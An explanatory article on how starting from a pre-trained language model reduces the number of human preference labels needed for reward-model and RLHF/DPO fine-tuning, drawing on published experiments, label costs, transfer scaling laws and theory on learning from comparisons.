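# How starting from a pre-trained model reduces the labels needed for preference-based fine-tuning

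## What is preference-based fine-tuning, and where does the pre-trained model come in?

Preference-based fine-tuning changes a machine-learning model's behaviour by training it on human judgements about which of several outputs is better. It suits tasks where people can judge the results but can't write a formula to score them, such as summarising an article. In the best-known version, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), developers first use the judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs. They then use the scores to train the original model. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017) showed this working on Atari games and simulated robots in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*. People compared pairs of short clips covering less than 1% of the agent's behaviour, and about an hour of their time was enough to train some new behaviours.

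Two years later, Ziegler, Stiennon and colleagues (2019) applied the idea to text in *Fine-Tuning Language Models from Human Preferences*, starting from GPT-2 rather than from random weights. GPT-2 is an OpenAI language model that had already learned to predict the next token (a word or piece of a word) on a large collection of web pages. This earlier stage, called pre-training, needs no human judgements and produces what is called the base model. Since then, preference-based fine-tuning of language models has usually started from a base model. For example, Ouyang, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback*, turned GPT-3 into InstructGPT, a model that does what a user asks.

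Web text is plentiful and human judgements are expensive, so developers don't have to pay people to teach a model what it can learn from the text. How much this saves, and on what, is hard to determine and depends on where in the training process the base model is used.

### One label, from prompt to policy

For example, the prompt, x, might be a long Reddit post with a request to summarise it. The policy, the reinforcement-learning term for the model whose behaviour training is meant to change, writes two summaries, A and B. A person reads the post and both summaries and picks A, which gives one preference label.

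The label records only the order, not how much better A is or why. Researchers accept this because the alternatives are worse. In early experiments, Ziegler and colleagues found that people struggled to give consistent absolute scores. Writing a good summary is harder still, as Lambert points out in *Preference Data*, a chapter of his textbook on RLHF. Most people can tell a good answer from a bad one more easily than they can write a good one.

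The label now goes to the reward model, which takes a prompt and an answer and returns one number, r(x, y). To learn from a choice it needs a rule connecting numbers to choices, and the usual rule is the Bradley-Terry model:

P(A beats B) = exp r(x, A) / [exp r(x, A) + exp r(x, B)] = σ(r(x, A) − r(x, B))

Here σ(z) = 1 / (1 + exp(−z)), which turns any number into a probability. If the reward model gives A a score of 1.0 and B a score of 0.4, the difference is 0.6 and the predicted chance that a person prefers A is about 65%. Scores of 101.0 and 100.4 would give the same prediction. Lambert stresses in *Reward Modeling*, another chapter of the same book, that only differences matter. The scores therefore have no natural zero, and researchers set one by convention.

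Training then lowers the following loss, averaged over all the labels:

loss = −log σ(r(x, chosen) − r(x, rejected))

In the example the person chose A, and the loss is −log 0.65, or about 0.44. If the person had chosen B, it would have been about 1.04. Each update pushes the chosen answer's score up and the rejected answer's score down, in proportion to the probability the reward model gave to the wrong outcome (35% here). A pair that the model already predicts correctly with 99% confidence barely changes it.

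In practice, people usually compare more than two answers at a time, because reading the prompt takes time and they only have to read it once. Ziegler and colleagues asked for the best of four answers, and replaced the two-term fraction above with a four-term one. Ouyang and colleagues had labelers rank four to nine answers, which gives 6 to 36 pairs per ranking. Those pairs overlap heavily, and when the researchers shuffled them as if they were independent, the reward model overfitted in a single pass through the data. They therefore kept all the pairs from one prompt in the same training step.

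The last step is the policy update, and it needs no person at all. The policy writes an answer to a fresh prompt, the reward model scores it, and a reinforcement-learning algorithm (usually proximal policy optimisation, PPO) makes high-scoring answers more likely. Ziegler and colleagues ran two million of these episodes, in some cases against a reward model that had seen only 5,000 labels. The quantity that the policy maximises, though, is not r alone:

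R(x, y) = r(x, y) − β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)]

π(y|x) is the probability that the policy gives to the answer, ρ(y|x) is the probability that the model it started from gives to the same answer, and β sets how much the difference costs. If the policy has made an answer twice as likely as it was under ρ, the logarithm is 0.69, and with β at 0.1, the value that Ziegler and colleagues used for news summaries, the deduction is about 0.07. For an answer a thousand times as likely it is about 0.69. Averaged over the policy's own answers, the log-ratio is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence between the two models, hence the name KL penalty.

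The KL penalty keeps the model's answers close to ρ's because the reward model was trained on answers like those, and its scores become unreliable for very different ones. The penalty also helps meet requirements that the labels don't cover. In the 2019 experiments on style, people judged whether a continuation was cheerful or vividly descriptive, and the researchers relied on the penalty to keep it coherent and on topic.

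A popular shortcut does without the separate reward model. Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization* (DPO), started from the fact that the KL-penalised objective has an exact solution, which ties the best policy to the reward and to ρ. Read in the other direction, the same equation gives the reward in terms of the policy: r(x, y) equals β log[π(y|x) / ρ(y|x)] plus a term that depends only on the prompt. Bradley-Terry compares two answers to the same prompt, so that extra term cancels, and the loss becomes

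loss = −log σ(β log[π(A|x) / ρ(A|x)] − β log[π(B|x) / ρ(B|x)])

where A is again the preferred answer. Training raises A's probability relative to ρ and lowers B's, directly from the labels, with no scoring network and no need to sample new answers along the way. On sentiment, summarisation and dialogue, with models of up to 6 billion parameters, Rafailov and colleagues found it at least as good as RLHF with PPO. The labels themselves are the same kind of label.

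### Where the base model enters

In the RLHF pipeline the base model turns up in three places.

The pre-trained model forms the body of the reward model. Ziegler and colleagues kept all of GPT-2's internal layers and added a single linear layer with random weights to turn the final internal representation into a score. In the small version they released, that representation is 768 numbers wide, so the new layer has roughly 768 weights, on top of a network with 124 million pre-trained weights. Training on the labels also adjusts the rest of the network, but even before the first label, the network can already represent what the post and the summaries contain.

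The pre-trained model is also the starting policy. Before it is trained on any preference labels, it already writes fluent English and sometimes a decent summary, so the two candidates are worth comparing. A policy with random weights would produce noise, and a person's choice between two such outputs would provide no information about summaries.

And it is the reference, ρ, in the KL penalty, where it goes on acting throughout training by making departures from ordinary text costly.

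DPO folds the reward model into the policy, which leaves one trained network and one frozen reference, both from the same source.

The model in these positions has often already been through supervised fine-tuning, in which it trains on example answers. For InstructGPT, Ouyang and colleagues first fine-tuned GPT-3 on about 13,000 prompts with demonstrations. They then built the reward model from a fine-tuned model with its output layer removed, and computed the KL penalty against the supervised model. The models can differ in size. InstructGPT's reward models had 6 billion parameters, while its largest policy had 175 billion. Demonstrations also take human work, so a count of comparisons alone understates the labeling required.

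"Training from scratch" is ambiguous because either the reward model or the policy could start from random weights while the other is pre-trained. These two experiments would measure different reductions in the labels needed. If the policy starts from random weights, the KL penalty serves no purpose, because it keeps the policy close to a model that outputs gibberish.

### Why labels are the scarce input

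The price of a single label varies widely. For *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), which curated public preference data for reward models, fewer than 20 annotators produced 2,000 to 3,000 labels a week over about nine months, at an estimated $0.10 to $0.70 each. *JudgmentBench* (Yang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) collected 1,530 comparisons and 1,539 rubric scores of legal work from practising attorneys. It valued their time at about $48,500, an imputed figure because much of the work was pro bono. That averages about $16 a judgement, but rather less for a comparison, which took under half as long as a rubric score.

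The price per label is also only part of the total cost. Lambert describes a smaller commercial contract as costing around $500,000, with weekly deliveries over six weeks, and expects a good share of the early batches to be thrown away. A laboratory also can't simply stockpile labels, because they work best when the answers come from the model in training or a closely related one, and the model in training keeps changing.

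People comparing answers spend most of their time reading. The 21 evaluators in *PERSONAJUDGE* (2026) needed just under a minute for a plain choice, and about six minutes when they also had to explain their reasoning aloud. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (CH-Wang, Svegliato and colleagues, 2025), people were given a difficult question, a source document and two long answers, and took an average of 419 seconds, or about seven minutes, to make a plain choice. Also marking the passages they liked and disliked added only 9% to that time.

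Even then, people often disagree. Ouyang and colleagues found that their trained labelers agreed with each other 72.6% of the time. In the 2019 work, the researchers agreed with each other on the best of four answers about 60% of the time, where guessing would give 25%. They agreed with their paid labelers only 38% of the time on sentiment and 46% on Reddit summaries. CH-Wang and colleagues report a Fleiss kappa of 0.47, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People are not fully consistent with themselves either. *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026) reports that ten participants who repeated their comparisons three days later favoured the same answer 68.0% of the time. That figure comes from only 75 comparisons, so it could easily be off by ten points.

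For a rough estimate, suppose that every pair has a right answer and that each labeler finds it independently with the same probability. Agreement of 72.6% then implies that a labeler is right about 84% of the time, so about one label in six is wrong, and more labels are needed to outweigh the errors. These assumptions are too simple, because some disagreement reflects real differences in taste. CH-Wang and colleagues treat such disagreement as information about the range of human preferences, and collecting more labels will not remove it.

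### Three ways of measuring sample efficiency

Sample efficiency means how few labels a method needs to reach a given level of performance. Published results express it in three ways that are easy to confuse. In an invented example to illustrate the differences, a reward model built on a base model predicts 70% of held-out human choices correctly after training on 2,000 labels. The same network starting from random weights predicts 58% correctly with the same number of labels, and needs 40,000 to reach 70%.

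One way to measure the saving is to fix a performance target and count the labels needed to reach it with and without pre-training, such as 2,000 and 40,000. But authors often report only the first number. For example, 5,000 comparisons were enough for a style task in 2019, but without a from-scratch run we can't tell how many labels pre-training saved. The saving also depends on the target. If the from-scratch network levels off at 68%, the saving at 70% has no finite value. It also depends on what counts as a label. The InstructGPT reward models trained on rankings for about 33,000 prompts, which could be anywhere from roughly 200,000 to 1.2 million pairs.

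Another way is to fix the number of labels and compare performance, here 70% against 58%. This is the easiest experiment to run, because both models can use the same dataset. But the 12-point gap can't be converted into a number of labels without also knowing how quickly the weaker model improves with more of them.

The remaining measure is the effective data transferred, which *Scaling Laws for Transfer* (Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues, 2021) defines as the extra target data that a model of the same size would need, starting from scratch, to match the pre-trained one. In the invented example, this is 38,000 labels. The effective data multiplier, which is the total effective data divided by the data actually used, is 20. The paper gives the example of a 40-million-parameter model trained on ordinary text and then on 300,000 characters of Python code. Training on the text was worth about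 1,000 times as much Python as the model had seen.

This is the figure we would most like to have for preference labels, but Hernandez and colleagues measured it for next-token prediction on code, and they write that it is unclear how far their findings carry over to supervised or reinforcement learning. The multiplier also shrinks as the fine-tuning dataset grows, so a thousandfold multiplier on a tiny dataset does not predict the multiplier on a large one. There is also a limit to how far more pre-training can raise it. *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer* (2024) defines a "transfer gap", loosely the most that pre-training on one kind of data could contribute to another, even with an infinite supply of it.

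## How many labels does a pre-trained start save compared with training from scratch?

In experiments that train the same network twice, once from pre-trained weights and once from random ones, the saving ranges from tenfold to several hundredfold when data are scarce, though almost all of these experiments used something other than preference labels. They are still much more informative than comparing label counts from preference-learning papers published before and after the switch to pre-trained models. In 2017, Christiano and colleagues started both the policy and the reward model from random weights, and in 2019, Ziegler and colleagues started both from GPT-2. Both teams reported how many labels they used, but their tasks had so little in common that the counts are nearly useless for estimating the saving.

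### The label counts of 2017 and 2019

Christiano and colleagues began with eight tasks in MuJoCo, a physics simulator, where an agent controls a simulated body and has to make it run, hop, swim, balance or reach for a target. Each task has its own reward function, which the researchers hid from the agent. They asked people to compare clips one or two seconds long and used the hidden reward only to check the result. With 700 comparisons, the agent nearly matched one trained on the true reward. With 1,400 synthetic labels, where a program always picked the clip with the higher hidden reward, it did slightly better than the one trained on the true reward.

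The results were more mixed on seven Atari games, with 5,500 human comparisons for each. On Pong and BeamRider, 3,300 synthetic labels were enough to match or nearly match ordinary reinforcement learning. On Breakout and Space Invaders, the agent improved a lot but never matched it, and with human labels it never got past the first level of Q*bert. Agents also learned three behaviours that had no reward function. A simulated robot learned to do backflips from 900 comparisons, another learned to move forward on one leg from 800, and a car in the racing game Enduro learned to keep level with the traffic from about 1,300.

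These are small numbers for networks that started with random weights, but the networks and the problems were small too. The reward model for the robots had two layers of 64 units, and the function it had to learn was at most quadratic in its inputs. The researchers noted that a simpler method would have been enough for the robot tasks. Labels were also needed only to train the reward model, not for the policy's 50 million timesteps of practice in each Atari game.

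Starting from a random policy did use up some labels. In 175 of the 700 robot comparisons (a quarter) and 500 of the 5,500 comparisons for each Atari game, the clips came from a policy that had not yet learned anything.

Ziegler and colleagues used the 774-million-parameter version of GPT-2. For the style tasks, the model wrote four 24-token continuations of a book excerpt, and people chose the most cheerful, or the most vividly descriptive, of the four. After 5,000 of these choices, labelers preferred the tuned model to the untuned one 88% of the time for sentiment and 86% of the time for descriptiveness.

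Training on 20,000 labels instead of 5,000 made no measurable difference. The model trained on 5,000 won 48% of its comparisons against the model trained on 20,000 for sentiment, and 47% for descriptiveness. A model trained on 10,000 performed about the same. Quality dropped only with fewer than 5,000 labels, and not always. 2,500 labels were enough for sentiment, but the descriptiveness model trained on 2,500 did poorly, which the researchers attributed to chance in the reinforcement learning.

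Summarisation took many more labels. The main models for news articles and Reddit posts were each trained on 60,000 labels, each a choice of the best of four summaries. Labelers preferred these models' summaries to the untuned model's 91% of the time for news and 96% for Reddit, although the models had mostly learned to copy sentences from the source. In its 2019 announcement of the work, *Fine-tuning GPT‑2 from human preferences*, OpenAI wrote that summarisation "required" 60,000 labels, but the results are too mixed to support that figure. On Reddit posts, the 60,000-label model beat the 15,000-label model 79% of the time but lost to the 30,000-label model 60% of the time. On news, it beat the 30,000-label model 62% of the time but narrowly lost to the 15,000-label model.

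ROUGE, an automatic score based on word overlap with a reference summary, also doesn't show clearly whether more labels helped. As the labels increased from 15,000 to 30,000 to 60,000, the average score on Reddit posts rose from 10.1 to 11.0 to 11.2, but on news it went from 29.6 to 27.0 to 28.7. Ziegler and colleagues warn that training runs vary considerably and that repeating them with human labelers is expensive. So they may have needed considerably fewer than the 60,000 labels they collected.

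### Why these counts don't isolate the starting weights

The robots needed 700 labels without pre-training, and GPT-2 needed 5,000 with it. We can't infer the effect of pre-training from this difference, because judging whether a stick figure is moving to the right is much easier than judging prose.

The labels were also in different units. Choosing the best of four continuations shows that it is preferred to each of the other three, so 5,000 choices amount to 15,000 overlapping pairs. Label quality also varied by task. In the robot experiments, human labels ranged from half as efficient as synthetic ones to equally efficient. On the Atari games, 5,500 human labels often did about as well as 3,300 synthetic ones.

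The two studies also use different standards of success. Christiano and colleagues tested whether the agent could match one trained on the true reward. The 88% and 86% for GPT-2 measure how often people preferred the tuned model to the untuned one, which is an easier standard. Ziegler and colleagues ran one experiment closer to the 2017 standard. They trained a classifier on Amazon reviews and used it in place of the human, always choosing the continuation it scored as more positive, so the true reward was known. With a smaller, 124-million-parameter GPT-2, the policy needed 20,000 to 60,000 of these choices to do nearly as well as one trained directly on the classifier's score. That is at least four times the 5,000 labels the same method needed to meet the easier standard on much the same task.

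Researchers also choose how many labels to use, and they have little reason to use fewer when labels are cheap. Christiano and colleagues estimated that 5,000 labels would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, close to the $25 they spent on computing for one Atari run, and concluded that reducing the number of labels further would bring diminishing returns. *Reinforcement Learning with Pairwise Preferences in Long-Term Decision Problems* (2026) describes an experiment that followed their 2017 procedure on MuJoCo tasks but used 100,000 comparisons, more than a hundred times the original 700. That is most of the 124,750 distinct pairs that can be made from the 500 recorded attempts at each task, so the total reflects how many comparisons the researchers could get rather than how many a reward model needs.

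### The same classifier with and without pre-training

A controlled comparison keeps the task, labels and network fixed and changes only the starting weights. Howard and Ruder (2018) ran an early one for text in *Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Text Classification*. They used an LSTM, a recurrent network that was standard for language before the transformer. They first trained it to predict the next word in 28,595 Wikipedia articles, about 103 million words. They then continued this training on the task's own text, without using the labels. Finally, they added two small layers with random weights on top and trained the whole network to classify texts.

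With 100 labelled film reviews from the IMDb dataset, the pre-trained network classified reviews as positive or negative as accurately as a network trained from scratch on 1,000. On AG, a collection of news articles in four topics, 100 labels matched 2,000. These tenfold and twentyfold savings come from a version trained on no task text beyond the 100 labelled examples. When Howard and Ruder also trained the network on unlabelled text from the task (50,000 reviews or 100,000 articles), 100 labels matched 10,000 on IMDb and 5,000 on AG. The hundredfold saving in their abstract is this second IMDb figure, so it combines the benefit of pre-training on Wikipedia with the benefit of training on unlabelled film reviews.

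The advantage was smaller where labels were plentiful. With the full training sets, pre-training on Wikipedia cut the error on TREC-6, which has about 5,500 questions sorted by type, from 10.67% to 5.69%. On IMDb, with 25,000 reviews, the error fell from 5.63% to 5.00%. On AG, with 120,000 articles, it fell only from 5.52% to 5.38%. The tasks differ in other ways too, so this comparison doesn't isolate the effect of size, but it agrees with the experiments that varied the number of labels within a task.

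Howard and Ruder also report an IMDb error of 9.93% for a classifier trained from scratch, which seems to contradict the 5.63% without pre-training. The 5.63% network was probably not trained on Wikipedia, but was still trained to predict the words of the reviews before it was trained on any labels. If so, training on the review text accounts for most of the improvement from 9.93% to 5.00%, and Wikipedia for a small part. How many labels pre-training saves therefore depends heavily on whether the "from scratch" model can be trained on unlabelled text from the task.

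The saving also depends on how the pre-trained network is fine-tuned. When Howard and Ruder trained only its last layer, the error on TREC-6 was 16.09%, compared with 13.36% for a network trained from random weights. Training only the last layer also did worse than training from scratch on AG. Their best results came from unfreezing the layers one at a time and giving the lower layers smaller updates. The comparison may favour the pre-trained network, because they chose the training settings to suit their own method on IMDb. A from-scratch network with its own settings might have closed some of the gap.

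Someone with 100 labels and no pre-trained model would normally train a simple classifier, not a large network from scratch. *The merits of Universal Language Model Fine-tuning for Small Datasets* (2019) compares the same method with traditional classifiers, using between 100 and 1,600 labelled Dutch book reviews. The pre-trained model performed better. This comparison is closer to the choice people face in practice, but the two approaches differ in method as well as starting weights, so it can't show how much of the gain came from pre-training.

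A reward model is built much like these classifiers, so the tenfold and twentyfold figures are the closest well-controlled evidence for text. But labelers often disagree about preferences, whereas nearly everyone will agree that a news article about football belongs under sport.

### A formula for the saving

Hernandez and colleagues ran this kind of comparison across a wide range of model and dataset sizes, and found that a short formula described the results. They trained transformers in three ways:

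- on Python code from random weights;
- on English text first and then on Python;
- on an equal mix of text and code in other programming languages, and then on Python.

The text consisted of 24 billion characters from web pages, Wikipedia and books. The Python consisted of 22 billion characters from public GitHub repositories, and the researchers held back 3% of it for testing. Model sizes and Python dataset sizes each spanned about four orders of magnitude, and the researchers trained every model until its test performance stopped improving.

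They compared the models by their loss on the test code (how badly they predicted the next token). When Python was scarce, the effective data transferred, D_T (how much extra Python the pre-training was worth), followed a power law:

D_T = k (D_F)^α (N)^β

D_F is the number of characters of Python used in fine-tuning, N is the number of parameters (excluding those that encode vocabulary and position), and k, α and β are constants fitted to the results. D_T is much larger than D_F here, so the effective data multiplier is roughly D_T divided by D_F. The table gives both sets of constants and the multipliers they imply for a 40-million-parameter model.

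| Pre-training data | k | α | β | Multiplier at 300,000 characters | Multiplier at 3 million characters |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| English text | 19,000 | 0.18 | 0.38 | about 470 | about 72 |
| Half text, half non-Python code | 210,000 | 0.096 | 0.38 | about 1,800 | about 230 |

For a model pre-trained on English text and fine-tuned on 300,000 characters of Python, N^β is 40 million to the power 0.38, or about 774, and (D_F)^α is 300,000 to the power 0.18, or about 9.68. Multiplying these by 19,000 gives 142 million characters, about 470 times the amount of Python the model had seen.

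With ten times as much Python, only the (D_F)^α term changes, growing by a factor of about 1.5. The effective data transferred rises to 215 million characters, but the real dataset is ten times larger, so the multiplier falls to about 72. The effect of pre-training is therefore closer to adding a fixed amount of data, here somewhere between 100 and 250 million characters of Python, than to multiplying the dataset by a fixed factor, and it helps most when there is little fine-tuning data. The amount added would be exactly fixed if α were 0, whereas the multiplier would not shrink as the dataset grew if α were 1.

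Hernandez and colleagues interpret α as a measure of how close the pre-training and fine-tuning data are, with smaller values meaning closer. Code in other languages is closer to Python than English is, and α is lower for the mixture that includes such code. β didn't change with the pre-training data, and they suggest that it depends only on the type of model and the target. With β at 0.38, pre-training replaces about 2.4 times as much fine-tuning data for a model ten times larger.

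For this same 300,000-character example, Hernandez and colleagues read a thousandfold multiplier off their plot of the training runs, and that is roughly double the formula's result. A formula with three constants will miss individual points when it covers models of such different sizes, and a factor of two is not a large miss on that scale. But it does mean these multipliers are only good as orders of magnitude.

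The researchers also tested whether the benefit came from stray Python code in the English text, and concluded that most of it came from the English itself. Before any fine-tuning, their larger text-trained models predicted Python about as well as if they had trained from scratch on an amount of Python equal to 0.3% of the text. The researchers then mixed that much Python into the text. If stray code explained the whole benefit, this should have doubled the effective amount of Python, but it went up 4.5 times. The original text must therefore have contained far less than 0.3% Python.

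The results suggest that using a smaller from-scratch model would have changed this comparison little, although 40 million parameters may be too many for training on only 300,000 characters. When data were scarce, the loss of from-scratch models levelled off as their size increased, while pre-trained models kept improving.

The formula holds only when data are scarce, which the paper defines as at most 10% of the data a model would need to get within 1% of its best possible performance. When small models had plenty of Python data, pre-training made them somewhat worse.

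The constants don't apply to preference labels, because the target here was unlabelled code. D_F counts characters, so k would have to be refitted before anyone could set D_F to 5,000 comparisons. Hernandez and colleagues leave supervised and reinforcement learning to future work, and mention people's preferences between summaries as an example of data expensive enough to justify the effort. They also suggest a cheap way to decide whether to buy more labels, which is to fine-tune on 1% and 10% of the existing ones and see how quickly performance improves.

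The saving on preference labels could be larger or smaller than the saving on code. Even a from-scratch model learns a little from every character of Python, because it has to predict each one. A choice between two answers carries at most one bit of information, however long the answers are, so a network that had to learn to read from these choices alone would need an enormous number of them. But some preferences are easy to predict from superficial features. If people simply liked longer answers, a tiny network with random weights could learn that from a few dozen labels, and pre-training would save almost none.

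### The missing experiment on human preferences

The closest thing to a matched experiment on preference data comes from *Bleeding Edge*, a team combat video game. In *Aligning Agents like Large Language Models*, Jelley, Cao and colleagues (2024) trained an agent that saw only what a player would see on the screen. They trained a 103-million-parameter transformer to imitate 9,875 hours of recorded human play, then fine-tuned it on 300 good examples of the task, which was to cross an island to one of three launch pads. The preference training aimed to make the agent always choose the same pad.

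A program labeled the comparisons. It ranked attempts that reached the preferred pad first, those that reached another pad second, and those that reached none last. Within each group, it preferred the faster attempt. Jelley and colleagues then trained two kinds of reward model on the same comparisons. One took the pre-trained agent's internal representations as input. The other had an equivalent architecture but took a random projection of the observations, which scrambles them with random weights.

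The reward models built on the agent were more accurate at every number of comparisons tested. With about 100 comparisons, they ranked more than 90% of held-out pairs correctly. The accuracy of the random versions varied widely. The researchers estimated that a person could have supplied the 100 labels in under an hour.

This is direct evidence that pre-trained representations help a reward model learn from few comparisons, but it doesn't show how many times fewer labels they need, because Jelley and colleagues did not work out how many labels the random version would have needed to perform as well. The comparison also overstates the advantage of pre-training, because the random projection seems to have stayed fixed during training, whereas a network trained from scratch could have adjusted its early layers to the task. The labels were also unusually clean, with no mistakes, and they covered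 every pair in a set of attempts, so about 15 attempts are enough to produce 100 labels.

For the policy, the same team compared agents with and without the 9,875 hours of imitation, training both on the 300 examples. About 20% of attempts failed without pre-training and about 10% with it. Because the 300 examples were demonstrations, not preferences, the result doesn't measure a saving in preference labels. The team didn't try to train a policy on preferences from random weights, presumably because an agent acting at random never reached any of the pads, while the imitation-trained agent reached one 56% of the time before training on the 300 examples.

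Nobody appears to have published the equivalent experiment for text, which would train a reward model or a policy on the same human preference labels twice, once from pre-trained weights and once from random ones. Most researchers treat the pre-trained start as a requirement. Ziegler and colleagues said they used GPT-2 because the reward model "needs to understand language", and did not test random weights. *Everyone Deserves A Reward* (2023) asserts, citing earlier work, that reward models always require pre-trained language models. Even *BabyStories* (2023), which studied whether reinforcement learning can help deliberately small language models write better stories, used a reward model built on the pre-trained GPT-2 Large.

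Researchers have compared starting points, but not pre-trained ones with training from scratch. Ouyang and colleagues found that InstructGPT's reward model did about equally well whether they started it from GPT-3 or from the supervised model, both of which are pre-trained. *Data Driven Reward Initialization for Preference based Reinforcement Learning* (2023) compares several ways of setting a reward model's initial weights, all without large-scale pre-training, on small grids that an agent moves around in. A method that gave nearly every square the same starting reward produced more consistent results than the usual random schemes. Results from scratch can therefore depend on how the initial weights are set, and a careless choice of random weights could exaggerate the saving from pre-training.

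A reward model trained from scratch on the 2019 sentiment task would have little text to learn from. Each question showed an excerpt of 32 to 64 tokens and four continuations of about 20 tokens each, so 5,000 questions contain roughly 640,000 tokens. GPT-2's vocabulary has 50,257 entries, so each would appear about 13 times on average. Since common words take up most of any text, a large part of the vocabulary would appear at most twice. The model would have to learn both what words mean and which continuations people find cheerful from this text and 5,000 choices, each carrying at most two bits of information.

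Training from scratch might partly work for sentiment. A few hundred words, such as "smiled" and "terrified", indicate much of the sentiment, and a small model could learn them from a moderate number of labels. The true saving from pre-training may therefore be closer to the tenfold that Howard and Ruder found on film reviews than to the factor of hundreds found on code. To judge whether a summary is accurate, however, a reward model has to interpret both the article and the summary well enough to detect a contradiction, and a network with random weights seems very unlikely to learn that from 60,000 choices.

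## Why can a reward model learn from a few thousand comparisons?

GPT-2 already represents cheerful and gloomy sentences differently, so a reward model built on it doesn't need labels to learn that difference. The labels only have to show which differences people care about. A simple statistical argument suggests that a few thousand labels could be enough, but it assumes that training adjusts only the reward model's last layer. In practice, training adjusts every weight, and the evidence behind explanations for why this still works comes mostly from tasks other than predicting preferences.

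### Finding a direction among existing features

For each prompt and answer, the last pre-trained layer outputs a list of numbers, the features φ(x, y). The simplest reward model leaves these features as they are and learns one weight for each. Its score, θ · φ(x, y), is the sum of the features multiplied by their weights. Putting this score into the Bradley-Terry formula gives

P(A beats B) = σ(θ · [φ(x, A) − φ(x, B)])

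This is logistic regression, a standard method for predicting yes-or-no outcomes, applied to the difference between the two answers' features. Suppose there are only two features, cheerfulness and length, with weights of 0.8 and 0.1, and answer A is one unit more cheerful and two units shorter than answer B. The score gap is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6, so the model predicts that a person will pick A about 65% of the time. Real features rarely have such clear meanings, but training still uses the labels to find the direction in feature space along which answers get better.

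Zhu, Jordan and Jiao (2023), in *Principled Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback from Pairwise or K-wise Comparisons*, showed how quickly this fit improves. If the true reward really is a weighted sum of d known features, then after n comparisons, with probability at least 1 − δ,

mean squared error in the score gap ≤ C² (d + log(1/δ)) / n

where C is a constant and the average runs over the pairs in the training data. The error therefore falls roughly as d/n. Doubling the labels halves it, and doubling the features doubles it. The number of weights in the layers that produce the features doesn't appear in the formula, because those weights stay fixed.

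A small error on the training pairs doesn't guarantee a good policy. Zhu and colleagues constructed a case with four possible answers where always picking the highest-scoring one loses at least 0.1 of reward on average, however many labels there are. In their analysis, lowering the scores of answers that the data rarely cover fixes the problem. They present this as a theoretical reason for keeping the policy close to its starting point, as the KL penalty does.

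### The numbers for GPT-2

The 774-million-parameter GPT-2 that Ziegler and colleagues used has 1,280 final features, so with 5,000 labels, d/n is about 0.26. If d were instead all 774 million weights, d/n would be about 155,000 and the bound would be useless.

A ratio of 0.26 still leaves room for large errors. Standard large-sample theory puts the mean squared error at 4d/n or more for pairwise comparisons. Choosing the best of four similar answers gives about 1.5 times as much information as choosing between two, so Ziegler and colleagues' 5,000 choices were equivalent to about 7,500 pairwise comparisons. The typical error in the score gap is then at least 0.8. A true gap of 0.6 could easily be estimated as −0.2 or 1.4, so the model might predict 45% or 80% instead of 65%. That is accurate enough for pairs where nearly everyone agrees, but poor for close ones.

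The regression can also have no best finite fit. This happens when some direction in feature space predicts every training choice correctly, because the loss then keeps falling as the weights grow. Candès and Sur proved in *The Phase Transition for the Existence of the Maximum Likelihood Estimate* (2018) that, with many normally distributed features, this failure appears abruptly once the ratio of features to labels passes a threshold. The threshold is one half for random labels, so 1,280 features can perfectly fit around 2,500 random pairwise labels. It is lower when the labels follow a real preference. *Jeffreys-prior penalty for high-dimensional logistic regression* (2023) explains that even below the threshold, the usual estimates need correcting if the number of features is a sizeable fraction of the number of labels.

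Ziegler and colleagues found no measurable difference between 5,000 and 20,000 labels, although by this estimate 5,000 should have been barely adequate and 20,000 clearly better. One possible reason is that far fewer than 1,280 directions matter. If 100 of them accounted for nearly all the relevant differences, the typical error at 5,000 labels would be about 0.2. Zhu and colleagues similarly suggest that the features of meaningful text usually occupy only a small part of the available space, but they don't measure this. Brief training also limits overfitting, which is why Ziegler and colleagues went through their labels only once.

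Reward models that leave the features fixed can work well. *Differentially Private Preference Data Synthesis for Large Language Model Alignment* (2026) compares a linear reward model with a fully fine-tuned GPT-2 on HH-RLHF, Anthropic's collection of human choices between chatbot answers. The linear model predicted 66% of the choices and GPT-2 predicted 62%. This supports the regression argument only if the linear model's features were no better than GPT-2's. Tao, Du and Li (2025), in *Limited Preference Data?*, trained a small network on the frozen final features of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. They expanded 1,000 human-labeled pairs with synthetic variations of the features, and report better results than full fine-tuning on data expanded with generated text. But their Llama had already been instruction-tuned, so some of its useful features may have come from earlier human feedback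 rather than pre-training.

### Training usually changes every weight

*Probing Preference Representations* (2025) notes that developers of most reward models train the transformer along with the linear layer, so the features change during training. Zhu and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote that InstructGPT's features can change during reward training, and say they treat the features as fixed to simplify the theory.

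The small output layer therefore can't be the whole explanation. A network with 774 million adjustable weights could memorise 5,000 choices and learn nothing that applies to new text. To explain why it doesn't, we need a reason to think that fine-tuning a pre-trained model searches a much smaller space than the number of weights suggests.

### Intrinsic dimension

Aghajanyan, Zettlemoyer and Gupta (2020), in *Intrinsic Dimensionality Explains the Effectiveness of Language Model Fine-Tuning*, tried to measure the size of that space. The intrinsic dimension of a task is the smallest number of adjustable parameters that can solve it to a chosen standard, starting from a given model. Finding it exactly is not computationally feasible, so they estimated an upper limit by training in random subspaces:

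θ = θ₀ + P(z)

Here θ₀ is the full set of pre-trained weights, z is a short list of d numbers that starts at zero, and P is a fixed random projection that spreads those d numbers over all the weights. Training changes only z. Every weight can still change, but only in the combinations that P allows. The researchers repeated this for many values of d and recorded the smallest value, which they call d₉₀, that reached 90% of ordinary fine-tuning's score. For example, if ordinary fine-tuning reached 85% accuracy, the target was 76.5%.

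They tested two families of pre-trained models, BERT and RoBERTa, on two tasks that involve judging whether two texts mean the same thing. MRPC has about 3,700 training examples and QQP has about 363,000. These are the results from a version of the method that also learns how strongly to adjust each layer:

| Model | d₉₀ on MRPC | d₉₀ on QQP |
|---|---|---|
| BERT-Base | 1,608 | 8,030 |
| BERT-Large | 1,037 | 1,200 |
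| RoBERTa-Base | 896 | 896 |
| RoBERTa-Large | 207 | 774 |

RoBERTa-Large has more than 300 million weights, but a few hundred random directions were enough. Random directions are a crude choice, so the researchers expect the true figures to be much lower.

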